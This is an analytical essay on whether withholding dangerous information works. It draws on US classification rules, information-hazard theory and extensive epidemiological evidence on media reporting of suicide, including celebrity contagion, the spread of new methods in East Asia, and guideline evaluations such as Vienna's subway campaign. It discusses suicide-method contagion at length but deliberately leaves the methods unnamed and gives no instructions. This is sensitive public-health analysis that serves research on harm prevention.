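# Does restricting dangerous technical information work? Evidence from suicide reporting, state secrecy and other precedents

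## What is restricted, by what means, and what counts as success

Governments, editors, scientists and AI developers sometimes withhold true information because someone could use it to hurt people. They keep weapon designs secret, leave details out of scientific papers, and ask newspapers not to describe how a person died by suicide. These restrictions are meant to prevent harm by keeping people from learning how to do it. Evidence is needed to judge whether they work in practice, how long the protection lasts, and how much it hinders people who want the same information for good reasons.

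One well-known precedent is the voluntary guidance that health bodies give journalists on reporting suicide. The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued such guidelines in 2000. In the fourth version, *Preventing suicide* (2023), WHO asks the media not to describe the method, identify the place, report the details of a suicide note, or make the death the top story, because more suicides often follow a widely publicised one (the Werther effect). It also asks for stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis, because there is growing evidence that suicides fall after such stories (the Papageno effect).

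The other precedent is classification, a legal system that restricts access to official information. American officials classify under *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They sort information into three levels by the harm to national security they could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Access requires a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It exempts basic research with no clear relation to national security and forbids indefinite secrecy. The default term is 10 years, which an official can extend to 25, with longer terms for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons also have a separate legal category, Restricted Data, which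 makes information secret by subject, regardless of who produces it.

### What a publication can supply

This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term introduced in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). It means a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from lies and errors.

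A dangerous publication can supply just the idea that something is possible. In Bostrom's example, once one country has shown that an atomic bomb works, others are more likely to try to build one, and to succeed. A publication can also draw attention to one option among many. Someone who wants to do harm has a very long list of options to search, and public alarm about one of them shortens the search even when every fact involved is already in the library. Finally, a publication can supply working know-how, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a pathogen.

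A restriction that reduces one hazard can leave another in place or make it worse. A paper with the specifications cut out still reveals that the thing can be done, and a ban that makes headlines draws attention to what it bans. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two more serious cases, in which a warning prompted a weapons programme without having to contain any instructions. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons useful and began a programme of its own. Much later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one.

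Most of what WHO's suicide guidelines ask journalists to avoid concerns prominence, repetition and tone. Only the advice on method, and perhaps on place, concerns know-how, and hardly anyone needs a newspaper to learn that suicide is possible. Tone matters because a vivid account can set off states of mind that a dry one would not, which Bostrom calls an "evocation hazard". So even if the guidelines save many lives, that would be evidence about the effects of publicity and tone at least as much as about technical detail. Anyone who wants to apply the result to weapon designs has to account for this difference.

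### The means, from weakest to strongest

A restriction here means any deliberate step that makes information harder for the public to get. The mildest kind is a voluntary guideline, which depends on publishers' willingness to follow it.

Editorial or peer review has more force, since a journal can refuse a paper or ask for cuts. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin asked to publish without its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. But review comes late, after researchers have done the work and often after colleagues have heard about it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row at that stage draws attention to the finding and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear.

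Under managed access, only vetted users get the information or tool. Removal takes the material away from all users of a service, as when a platform deletes a page or an AI developer leaves chosen material out of the text a model learns from (data filtering). The company controls only its own service, so copies elsewhere remain.

Classification is a form of managed access backed by state penalties. A criminal ban is the strongest of these measures because it can apply to people who never worked for the government or signed a secrecy agreement, and it can punish them for publishing, or in some versions possessing, material they wrote themselves.

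These restrictions are ordered by how coercive they are, which is different from how well they work. A guideline that every newsroom in a small country follows may keep more information from the public than a criminal law whose targets run their websites from abroad.

### Four things people mean by "it works"

Saying that a restriction works may mean that people follow the rule, that the information has become harder to find, that harm has fallen, or that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The first is the easiest to measure but the least interesting, and each can be true while the next is false.

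The American classification system has good data on whether its rules are followed. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined at five agencies. The most common fault was a missing list of sources. These data are useful for running a secrecy system, but even an error rate of zero would not show whether a foreign government had learned something it should not have.

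Officials can also comply with secrecy rules when the information is no longer secret. Under the Obama administration's order, a leak does not automatically declassify a document, so officials can keep marking and handling it as classified after newspapers around the world have printed it.

Making information harder to find may not reduce harm, since the people who matter may already know it or have another method. A restriction can also reduce harm and still not be worthwhile. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) records a discussion, among the board's members and others, of how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence, which harms security as well as openness. Similarly, in the botulinum case, withholding the sequence reduced the number of groups able to work on a treatment, according to Lewis and colleagues,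 and when other laboratories did receive strains, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the failure of existing antitoxins. There are also legal and ethical objections to restriction.

### Two very different audiences

Suicide reporting guidelines and state secrecy are aimed at different people. The WHO guidelines are meant to protect vulnerable readers, meaning people who have attempted or considered suicide, have been close to a suicide, or identify with the person who died. For many of them, the danger is greatest during a crisis that may pass. Leaving out a detail or including a helpline number may therefore prevent a suicide just by delaying an attempt.

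Delay matters less against a determined adversary, who can look elsewhere, hire someone or work the thing out himself. Bostrom also points out that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and put more effort into pursuing it. Keeping a secret from him for five years only delays him, but the delay can still be very valuable because defences may improve in the meantime.

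Adversaries also differ in number and skill. Lewis and colleagues distinguish a world with a few highly sophisticated bad actors from one with many unsophisticated ones. Hiding an easy discovery from sophisticated actors achieves little, because they probably know it or soon will, and publishing it helps defenders. Secrecy may be more useful against unsophisticated actors, many of whom might never make even an easy discovery on their own. Its usefulness also depends on the task. A lone individual could exploit a flaw in banking software, but even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useless without something like a state's resources.

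Some suicidal people plan for months, and some attackers act on impulse and lose interest, so the two audiences overlap in how they behave. Still, a restriction's success with one group is weak evidence about the other until someone shows that both respond alike.

### A simple accounting

It helps to write down what has to be true for a restriction to prevent harm:

**harm averted = would-be users × share kept from the information × share for whom it was the binding constraint × share who do not substitute**

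Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step. The binding constraint is the one thing a would-be attacker lacks. Lewis and colleagues list money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice rather than reading) as other things he may be short of. Substitution means switching to another method, source or target.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would use a piece of information to do harm if they could, and a restriction keeps it from 60 of them. For 18 of those 60 (30%), the information was the only thing missing. A third of the 18 switch to another method of doing harm, and the other 12 do not. The restriction has kept the information from 60% of its targets and prevented 12 harmful acts.

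Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the result, so in that sense none matters more than the others. They differ in how much each can change.

| Factor | Starting value | Harm averted if the share rises by 0.1 | Harm averted if the share rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept from the information | 0.6 | 14 | 20 |
| Share for whom it was the binding constraint | 0.3 | 16 | 40 |
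| Share who do not substitute | 2/3 | 13.8 | 18 |

The binding-constraint share has the most room to rise because it starts lowest, at 0.3. The people who impose a restriction also control this factor least, and can influence it only by choosing carefully what to restrict. If the true share were 0.03, the restriction would prevent about one harmful act, however well people obeyed it. Perfect secrecy alone would raise the number of acts prevented only from 12 to 20. Doubling the number of would-be users, which has no upper limit, would double the number prevented to 24.

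Lewis and colleagues argue that when a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish, and that any piece matters less while many others remain unknown. They add that information can sometimes substitute for other resources. An attacker who can't afford expensive equipment, for example, may only need a shortcut that makes it unnecessary.

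Shares measured in separate groups can't simply be multiplied, because they may depend on each other. Say the information is the binding constraint for 30 of the 100 people. The 60 whom the restriction shuts out might include all of those 30 or none of them, so with the same rate of substitution, the harm averted could be anything from 20 down to 0. The overlap would be large if the people who give up the search soonest are also the ones who need the information most, and small if those who lack nothing else search the hardest.

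A restriction can also change the number of would-be users. Of the 70% for whom the information was not the binding constraint, some could have acted anyway, and others would have failed anyway because they lacked something else. Suppose publicity about a ban attracts newcomers who resemble the original hundred. If everyone in that 70% could have acted anyway, 14 newcomers are enough to cancel the gain of 12. If all of them would have failed anyway, it takes 67. In either case, an estimate of the ban's effect should include the backfire that Bostrom describes.

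### What each kind of study can show

No single kind of study measures every term in that product.

Population studies compare, for example, the number of suicides in the weeks after a famous death with the number expected from earlier years. The result is usually a rate ratio, the rate in one period or group divided by the rate in another. A rate ratio of 1 means no difference, 1.13 means 13% higher, and 0.89 means 11% lower. Such studies count real deaths in large populations, which is a great strength. But they test whether publicity does harm, and finding harm doesn't show that a guideline would prevent it. It is also hard to separate the effect of details in the coverage from the effect of the news itself.

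A before-and-after study tests the restriction directly. The crude version compares the average rate before the restriction with the average rate after it. *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects* (Mathes, Röding and colleagues, 2024) describes two faults in this comparison. If the rate was already falling, the restriction will appear to have caused the fall. And extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression towards the mean), so a government that acts after a terrible year will probably see an improvement whatever it does.

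The interrupted time series is the standard repair. Researchers take many measurements on both sides of a dated change, extend the old trend forward, and compare what happened with that extension. In its basic form the model is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where Y is the outcome, T is the time since the start, and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₁ is the old trend, β₂ captures a sudden jump or drop, and β₃ a change in slope. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, work through Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. With 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart trouble, they estimate a ratio of 0.894, a fall of about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.864 to 0.925.

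The method's weak point is its assumption that the old trend would have continued without the rule change, which no data can test. Researchers can mistake the effect of another event at about the same time, such as a new prevention campaign, for an effect of the restriction. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adding a comparison group or outcome that the change should not have affected, and deciding before looking at the data whether to expect a sudden drop or a gradual change in the trend. Reporting guidelines could produce either pattern, because newsrooms may adopt them on a given day or over several years.

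Historical records are the main evidence on state secrets. They can show who knew what and when, how a secret got out, and how long a rival took to catch up. But there are few cases, and nobody can rerun them without the secrecy. The records are also biased towards failures of secrecy, such as successful spying, because a project that a government never began for lack of information may leave no record.

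Statistical studies of secrecy have larger samples than the historical evidence. They compare hundreds or thousands of secret inventions or software flaws with similar ones that became public. But officials choose what to hide, so the secret items may have differed from the public ones from the start. These studies also often measure how widely the information spread or whether others built on it, which is the second measure of success, not the third.

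Case records of attackers come closest to identifying the binding constraint, because investigators can ask what a plotter had, what he lacked and where he failed. But selection is again a problem. People who gave up early because they could not find instructions are the ones a restriction is supposed to stop, and they seldom come to a court's attention.

Controlled experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without a source of information. Researchers then measure uplift, meaning how much better the group with the source does. But the participants are volunteers who don't want to hurt anyone, and they work for a limited time on a harmless substitute for the real task. These experiments can therefore estimate how much the information helps, but not how many people want it or what those people would do without it.

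## Do suicides rise after media reports? Population studies

The Werther effect is named after *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, Goethe's 1774 novel whose hero kills himself. Rumours spread that readers in several countries were copying him, and authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book, although nobody had counted the deaths. A century later the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation might influence a few people close to a suicide but could not change a national rate, and that those few would have died soon anyway. Most researchers agreed with him until the 1970s.

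### Counting deaths after front-page stories

Phillips (1974), in *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, listed the suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he compared the number of suicides in the United States in the month of the story, or in the next month if the story ran after the 23rd, with the average for the same month a year earlier and a year later. For instance, a Ku Klux Klan leader died at the start of November 1965. There were 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so the expected number for November 1965 was 1,652. The actual number was 1,710, which was 58 higher. Comparing the same month across years controls for seasonal variation, and averaging the years before and after controls for any steady trend.

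Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 such comparisons. If the stories had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, a result that lopsided would occur about 7 times in 10,000. The average excess was about 58 deaths over the month of the story and the month after. It was far larger for the most famous people. In the two months after Marilyn Monroe's death in 1962, for example, there were 303 more suicides than expected in the United States and 60 more in England and Wales.

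Suicides did not rise in the month before a story, as they should have if something else had caused a wave of suicides that included the famous one. Grief doesn't explain the rise after stories either, because suicides rose after the deaths of only five of eight presidents, about what chance would produce. Where suicides rose also fits imitation. British suicides jumped after the two stories that the *Daily Mirror* also put on its front page, and on average fell slightly after the stories it didn't.

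Phillips also argued that more publicity led to more deaths, but his evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The average excess was 25 deaths for stories that never reached the front page of the *New York Daily News*, 29 for those that spent one day there, 35 for two days, 83 for three and 198 for four. The averages for two, three and four days are based on only five stories in total, and the four-day figure comes from Monroe's death alone.

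Durkheim's point about timing is harder to rule out. If publicity only brought deaths forward by a month or two, a dip should have followed each rise, but none did. Phillips conceded that publicity might bring some deaths forward by longer. His data can't show whether a person who died after a report would otherwise have lived or would have died two years later anyway.

Monthly figures are also too coarse to show exactly when suicides rise or how long the rise lasts. In *Imitative Suicides*, Bollen and Phillips switched to daily counts and television news. They found that suicides rose only after the stories and that the effect probably lasted no more than 10 days.

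Other early findings weakened or disappeared when later studies added more years of data. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) reported 1,666 teenage suicides in the week after 38 broadcasts in 1973–1979, against 1,555 expected. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988), in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides*, extended the series to 1984 and found no link over the whole period. In 1981–1984, teenage suicides fell after such newscasts. When a later analysis extended the front-page series to 1977, prominent suicides as a whole no longer showed a significant effect, and only the deaths of celebrities did.

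### The 2020 meta-analysis

A 2005 review of 55 studies found a Werther effect in only 36% of the findings. Journalists who doubt the case for guidelines have reason to call that record mixed. But counting findings this way gives small studies the same weight as large ones and ignores the size of the effect. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, add that the review had no clear criteria for including studies, did not take their quality into account, and may have counted the same deaths more than once.

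Their own meta-analysis, in the *BMJ*, pools effect sizes. They included studies that compared suicides before and after non-fictional media reports, with at most two months of follow-up, and excluded studies that reused another study's data. They judged none of the remaining 31 studies to have a low risk of bias, and the main analyses use the 20 they judged to have a moderate risk.

| Type of reporting | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
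|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| A celebrity's suicide, method reported | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Any reporting on suicide, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

Suicides rose by 13% after celebrity suicides, and suicides by the same method rose by 30%. An additional article about suicide in general made no detectable difference.

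It is easy to read too much into that last result, because the ratio is per article and coverage comes in bursts. If the effects of successive articles multiply, 30 extra articles would mean a rise of about 6% at the central estimate, with a confidence interval from a 9% fall to a 27% rise. The five studies also grouped together all coverage that mentioned suicide, so lurid accounts may have raised the estimate while stories of recovery lowered it.

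The studies of celebrity suicides disagree with one another much more than chance would allow. I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond sampling error, was 83.5% for all suicides and 72.1% for suicides by the same method (about 75% counts as high). The type of celebrity may explain some of the disagreement. The rate ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, some of them regional politicians whom most people would not have known. None of the factors that the reviewers tried could explain the variation in the same-method result. The 13% increase is therefore an average over very different deaths, audiences and newspapers, and a poor forecast for any particular case.

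Three of the 14 studies examined the 2014 death of the actor Robin Williams. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of the three, the estimate fell from 1.13 to 1.10. It was also 1.10 when they included the studies with a serious risk of bias.

Publication bias may have inflated the 13% estimate. Reviewers check for it by plotting each study's result against its precision. Imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some studies were never published. In the main analysis, the gap was where studies with little or no effect would be, and a formal test for asymmetry was significant (P = 0.01). Such gaps can have other causes, and the plot of studies that used the same method had no gap.

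Suicides probably do rise after media reports of a celebrity's suicide, by somewhat less than 13% on average. Many studies would have to be missing for the true effect to be zero, and a recession or a bad winter would not easily explain the rise in suicides by the same method the celebrity used.

### Attention or know-how

The same-method result is only weak evidence that technical information kills, as the case of Robin Williams shows. According to MinnPost's *Media coverage of celebrity suicides linked to meaningful rise in suicide rates* (2020), American suicides rose by 10% in the five months after his death, or about 1,800 extra deaths. Suicides by his method rose by 32% and those by all other methods by 3%. These percentages imply that his method already accounted for roughly a quarter of all suicides, and that it was used in about three-quarters of the extra deaths. The coverage somehow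 steered people towards that method, but the method was already so common that hardly anyone could have learned from the news that it existed or how it worked.

The coverage drew attention to one familiar method and linked it with someone people admired. Such attention can increase the total number of suicides as well as shift people from one method to another, and the 3% rise in other methods suggests that it did a little of both.

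The meta-analysis could not have found much about know-how. It left out 19 papers on newly emerging methods, and its same-method analysis excluded new methods that had accounted for under 5% of suicides beforehand. These exclusions were sensible, because a percentage rise from almost nothing is meaningless and those studies usually ran for longer. But rare methods are the ones about which readers might lack information.

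A how-to book on suicide, written for people with terminal illnesses and recommending particular methods, became an American bestseller in 1991. *Increase in fatal suicidal poisonings and suffocations* (1994) compares national figures for 1991 with those for 1990. Deaths by one recommended method rose 31%, from 334 to 437. Deaths in a much larger category that included the other method rose 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change, nor did the number by any other method.

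The book may well have changed how people died and not how many. If so, information was not the binding constraint for these readers, in the terms set out earlier, because they would have used another method. But the figures can't establish this. The two increases add up to 274 deaths in a country that then had about 30,000 suicides a year. A total of that size can easily change by a couple of hundred from one year to the next by chance, so it could have stayed flat even if all 274 deaths were additional. The study also covers only one year on each side of publication, and the death statistics don't show who had read the book. According to the study, the data support an influence on the choice of method but do not prove it.

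### A new method in East Asia

In November 1998, newspapers in Hong Kong widely covered a suicide by a method that almost nobody there had used. *Regional Changes in … Suicide Rates in East/Southeast Asia* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tracks the change in suicides using national death records. Hong Kong had one death in the relevant category in 1997, 21 in 1998, 149 in 1999 and 325 in 2003, when that category made up a quarter of all suicides there. In Taiwan, the number rose from 15 in 1997 to 1,576 in 2006. The rise reached Japan in 2003 and South Korea in 2008, while Singapore had a much smaller one.

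This is about as good as population evidence for an information effect gets. The materials were already on sale, and there is no sign that they became easier to buy. The method spread first between places that share a written language, and reached Japan and South Korea years later. The region's economic crisis of 1997–1998 surely contributed to suicides in Hong Kong, but there is no obvious reason why a recession would favour one method, and Japan and South Korea had the same crisis without the same rise. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* (Paul, Mergl and Hegerl, 2017) cites interviews with people in Taiwan who had attempted suicide by this method, 87% of whom said the media had influenced their choice.

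Even so, the reports often described the method favourably as well as giving instructions. In societies with strong ideas about a good death, this may have mattered more than any technical detail. A newspaper that had named the method without explaining it might have done nearly as much damage.

By 2011 the five places had recorded 49,738 more deaths in the category than if each had stayed at its earlier level. Not all of these deaths were additional suicides, because some of these people would have died by other means. In Japan the category also included deaths by a different new method from 2008 onward. Chang and colleagues found that total suicides rose along with the new method in Hong Kong, in Taiwan and among Japanese women. Among Japanese men, other methods declined as the new one grew, which suggests that men used it in place of other methods. In South Korea and Singapore they found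 no link between the new method and total suicides.

Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Accessibility of the … Suicide Method in Mainland China*, summarize earlier research as showing that the method replaced others only to a limited extent. The best evidence for this is from Hong Kong, but it depends on which years are compared. The published percentages imply roughly 950 suicides in the city in 1998, 1,000 in 2000 and 1,270 in 2003. Between 1998 and 2003, deaths by the new method rose by 304 and all suicides by about 320, as if there had been no substitution. But between 1998 and 2000, deaths by the method rose by 158 and all suicides by only about 50, as if most early users had switched from other methods. The method may at first have drawn people who would have died by suicide anyway and later reached others, or the economy may have pushed up the total after 2000.

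### Older epidemics in England and Wales

Other new methods have also spread abruptly. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) compares the Taiwanese case with two from England and Wales, one between the world wars and one from 1975 to 1992. If people only switch from other methods to the new one, suicides by other methods should fall by about as much as suicides by the new one rise. The table shows the change in the yearly suicide rate per 100,000 people from the start to the end of each period.

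| Place and period | Sex | New method | All other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | Men | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
| | Women | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | Men | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| | Women | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | Men | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |
| | Women | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 |

Among British men, the decline in other methods offset about an eighth of the new method's growth in the earlier period and about a quarter in the later one, while in Taiwan there was no such offset. British women after 1975 were the exception, but they provide little evidence about substitution because so few of them used the new method. Their suicide rate nearly halved for other reasons.

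These offsets are correct only if suicides by other methods would otherwise have held steady. That is doubtful in Taiwan. Total suicides had been climbing since 1992, and Thomas and colleagues found no change in the trend when the new method arrived in 1999. Suicides by older methods had levelled off two years earlier, so the total might have levelled off too if the new method had never appeared. Alternatively, the earlier rise may have continued, with people using the new method in place of older ones. Thomas and colleagues think pure substitution is less likely but say they cannot tell from their data.

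To estimate roughly how many deaths were avoidable, they assume that 30% of the deaths by a new method would not otherwise have happened, a figure based on the fall in British suicides after a later change made the first of these methods harmless. This gives 205 to 312 avoidable deaths a year, depending on the epidemic. The assumption is reasonable, but it comes from the removal of a physical means, and people who can no longer use a method are in a different situation from people who have never heard of it.

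We also know little about what British newspapers printed during the two earlier epidemics, so those epidemics show that new methods can add deaths, but not that news coverage spread the methods. Thomas and colleagues describe a case from Sri Lanka with a clearer link to the press. After wide local coverage of two schoolgirls who died from a poison that had been rare in suicides, one hospital's cases rose from none in 1980 to 23, 46 and 103 in the next three years.

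On balance, information about a new suicide method seems able to cause deaths that would not otherwise have occurred, at least in some places, but the number of deaths is very uncertain. This conclusion applies only to new methods, which are a small part of what newspapers report about suicide.

### What people search for

Internet searches leave a record, which should make this easier to study. Paul and colleagues compared German searches for seven terms from 2007 to 2015 with suicides in a category of methods that had grown from 184 deaths a year to 537. They divided the deaths into eight groups by age and sex. Searches for one term closely tied to the category correlated strongly with the deaths, at between 0.75 and 0.93.

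Searches for "depression" also correlated with deaths, at 0.68 to 0.99. Searches for the name of the specific method that had spread in Asia showed no significant correlation in any group, and searches for suicide methods in general fell as deaths rose in all eight groups. With only nine yearly data points, almost any two things that both grew over the period will correlate strongly. The data also cannot show whether searches came before deaths or followed news about them, or whether anyone who searched went on to die. The paper rules out a causal reading, and it is hard to see the study as evidence in either direction.

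Records of individual deaths avoid part of this problem. In *Online harms?*, Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023) examined inquests and other official investigations for 544 of the 595 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2016. Of the 544, 68 (13%) were reported to have searched online for information about methods. Of these 68, 21 died by a method they had looked up and 12 by a different one. For the other 35, the method they had looked up was not recorded.

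Thirteen per cent is probably too low, because in most cases the records did not mention online activity, and the researchers counted those cases as having none. But a search before a death may not have contributed to it. Nearly half of the 21 used a method that was already common among young people, which they could have known about without searching. There is also no comparison group, so nothing is known about the young people who searched, found the same pages and survived. The series does show that some people in danger look for information about methods, though for the great majority there is no record that they did.

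### Fiction and stories of recovery

If attention and identification drive most of the effect, fictional suicides should produce it too, even though no real person has died. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, by Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, found a rate ratio of 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) for suicides after fictional portrayals. This figure comes from two studies, both about the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, so it is an estimate for one programme. For suicide attempts the ratio was 1.33, but the interval (0.84 to 2.09) is compatible with anything from a fall to a doubling. There were signs of publication bias here as well.

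Older studies of fictional suicides show how fragile these designs are. *The impact of suicide in television movies* reports that attempts rose from an average of 14 in the two weeks before each of four films broadcast in 1984–1985 to 22 in the two weeks after, and that there were more suicides than expected after three of the films. Phillips had reported a similar effect for soap operas. But *Impact of fictional television suicide stories on US fatalities* shows that he took his dates from newspaper summaries and got 8 of 13 wrong. Such errors invalidate a study that compares the days before an event with the days after it, and a more precise analysis found no effect.

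Hopeful stories may reduce suicides, which is called the Papageno effect. Thomas and colleagues cite research from 2010 that linked reports about people who coped with adversity in positive ways to fewer suicides. Population evidence for this effect is much thinner than for the Werther effect, partly because recovery is seldom front-page news, so researchers have few dated events to study. Editors may also run more hopeful stories when there are fewer suicides to report, in which case the fall in suicides would come before the stories.

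Still, if hopeful stories save lives, the null result for general reporting may reflect a mix of harmful and helpful stories. A newspaper that stopped writing about suicide altogether would then lose the benefit of the helpful stories as well as avoiding the harm from the others.

### What a reporting rule could remove

If a celebrity's death raises suicides by 13% for a month, 13 of every 113 suicides are extra, and a rule that removed the whole effect would prevent about 12% of the month's suicides. WHO's guidelines would prevent at most that share, because they still allow the media to report the death. None of the studies in the meta-analysis sorted coverage by how well it followed the guidelines. If most of the effect comes from learning that an admired person has died, careful wording will not remove much of it.

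A study of teenage suicide clusters in the United States by Madelyn Gould's team comes closer to the question. According to Medical Xpress's *Nationwide study finds US newspaper reporting of suicide linked with some teenage suicide clusters* (2014), clusters were more likely to follow stories that ran on the front page or described the death in considerable detail. Editors control both placement and detail, but they give more space to more shocking deaths, which might set off clusters whatever the paper printed.

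In 1967 Motto looked at seven cities where strikes had shut down the newspapers, expecting to find fewer suicides. Phillips reports that he did not. The test was crude, because seven cities are too few to rule out an effect of 10% or so, and a strike removes helpful stories as well as harmful ones.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues nevertheless call guidelines the best available intervention against imitation. Their data can't show this, though they may be right, since guidelines that burden newspapers little would be worthwhile even if they prevented few deaths. They also assume that newsrooms will comply. American newspapers followed the existing guidelines only moderately when Robin Williams died, according to MinnPost, so suicides rose after his death even with partial compliance.

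## Do reporting guidelines and bans prevent suicides? Before-and-after studies

A reporting guideline can prevent suicides only if journalists change what they publish and the change affects someone at risk. Researchers have often checked whether coverage changes but much less often whether deaths fall, and the best-known success comes from a single subway system.

### What the guidelines ask

WHO now publishes its guidelines jointly with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) lists the 14 recommendations in the 2023 version, eight of which are prohibitions. Under these, journalists should not report the method, the place or the details of any note, make the story a top news item, or repeat such stories unduly. They also should not use sensational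 headlines, photographs, recordings or social media links, reduce the death to a single cause, romanticise suicide, or present it as a solution to problems.

The other six are positive. Journalists should say where to get help, give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and report how people cope with suicidal thoughts or with stress. They should take particular care over celebrity deaths and interviews with bereaved people. They should also recognise that covering suicide may affect them. Early versions mostly covered avoiding harm, and WHO and IASP added more of the positive advice later. National guidelines are mostly similar and usually voluntary, though some professional bodies have written them into their codes of practice.

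### The Vienna subway

Vienna opened the first parts of its subway in 1978. Subway suicides rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and began talks with the press. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that the talks led to an agreement not to report suicides at all. Subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed down for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck), which counts attempts as well as deaths, reports a fall of more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second, and low numbers until 1996.

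The campaign started when suicides were at a peak, which is when regression towards the mean is most likely to exaggerate a campaign's effect. A burst of imitation might also have died out without the campaign. The counts were small too, so a few deaths could change the percentages a lot. A drop from 12 deaths in one half-year to 3 in the next would be a fall of 75%, but two more deaths in the second half-year would make it 58%.

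The numbers stayed low for about nine years, so a chance drop in one half-year is a poor explanation. A return to roughly the subway's level before 1984 is harder to rule out.

Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out in *News for life* that Etzersdorfer and Sonneck based their claim that coverage improved on their own observations, not on a systematic analysis. A time-series analysis published in 2007 did examine the coverage and found significant changes in its amount and quality. But the evidence covers only one city and one method, and a fall in subway suicides does not necessarily mean that fewer people died. Some may have used another method, and the subway accounted for so few of the city's suicides that even complete substitution would be hard to detect in the total.

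Vienna is no evidence for technical secrecy in any case, because everyone in the city already knew about the subway.

### Austria as a whole

The 2007 analysis also estimated that the guidelines prevented 81 suicides a year across the whole country, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 149. Austria then had about 2,000 suicides a year, so the central estimate amounts to a fall of about 4%.

The study's best evidence comes from comparing three areas of Austria, grouped by how widely people there read the newspapers that cooperated with the campaign. The fall was mainly in the area where readership was highest. A cause that affected the whole country equally, such as better treatment of depression, would not produce this pattern. But the areas may have differed in other ways, including how quickly their health services improved.

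However, Austria's suicide rate had been rising slightly until about 1987 and then began a long decline. A model that tests for a change in that year will find one, and its estimate of the guidelines' effect will include the effect of anything else that caused the change. The regional pattern makes it more likely that the guidelines contributed, but not that they account for the whole 4%.

### Fifteen evaluations together

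*Media Guidelines on the Reporting of Suicide*, a 2006 review, concluded that the evidence was too limited to tell whether guidelines had changed journalism or suicide rates. Twenty years later, the question about journalism has a reasonable answer. Scotti Requena and colleagues found 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries or regions, of which 14 measured the quality of reporting and only 3 measured deaths.

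For each recommendation, the reviewers calculated the share of articles that complied before and after the guidelines came out, and divided the later share by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means compliance improved.

| Outcome | Studies | Ratio, after to before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Does not describe the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
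| Does not reduce the death to a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Does not name or describe the place | 7 | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) |
| Says where to get help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Tells stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Uses no photographs, recordings or links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Suicides | 3 | 0.97 (0.84 to 1.11) |

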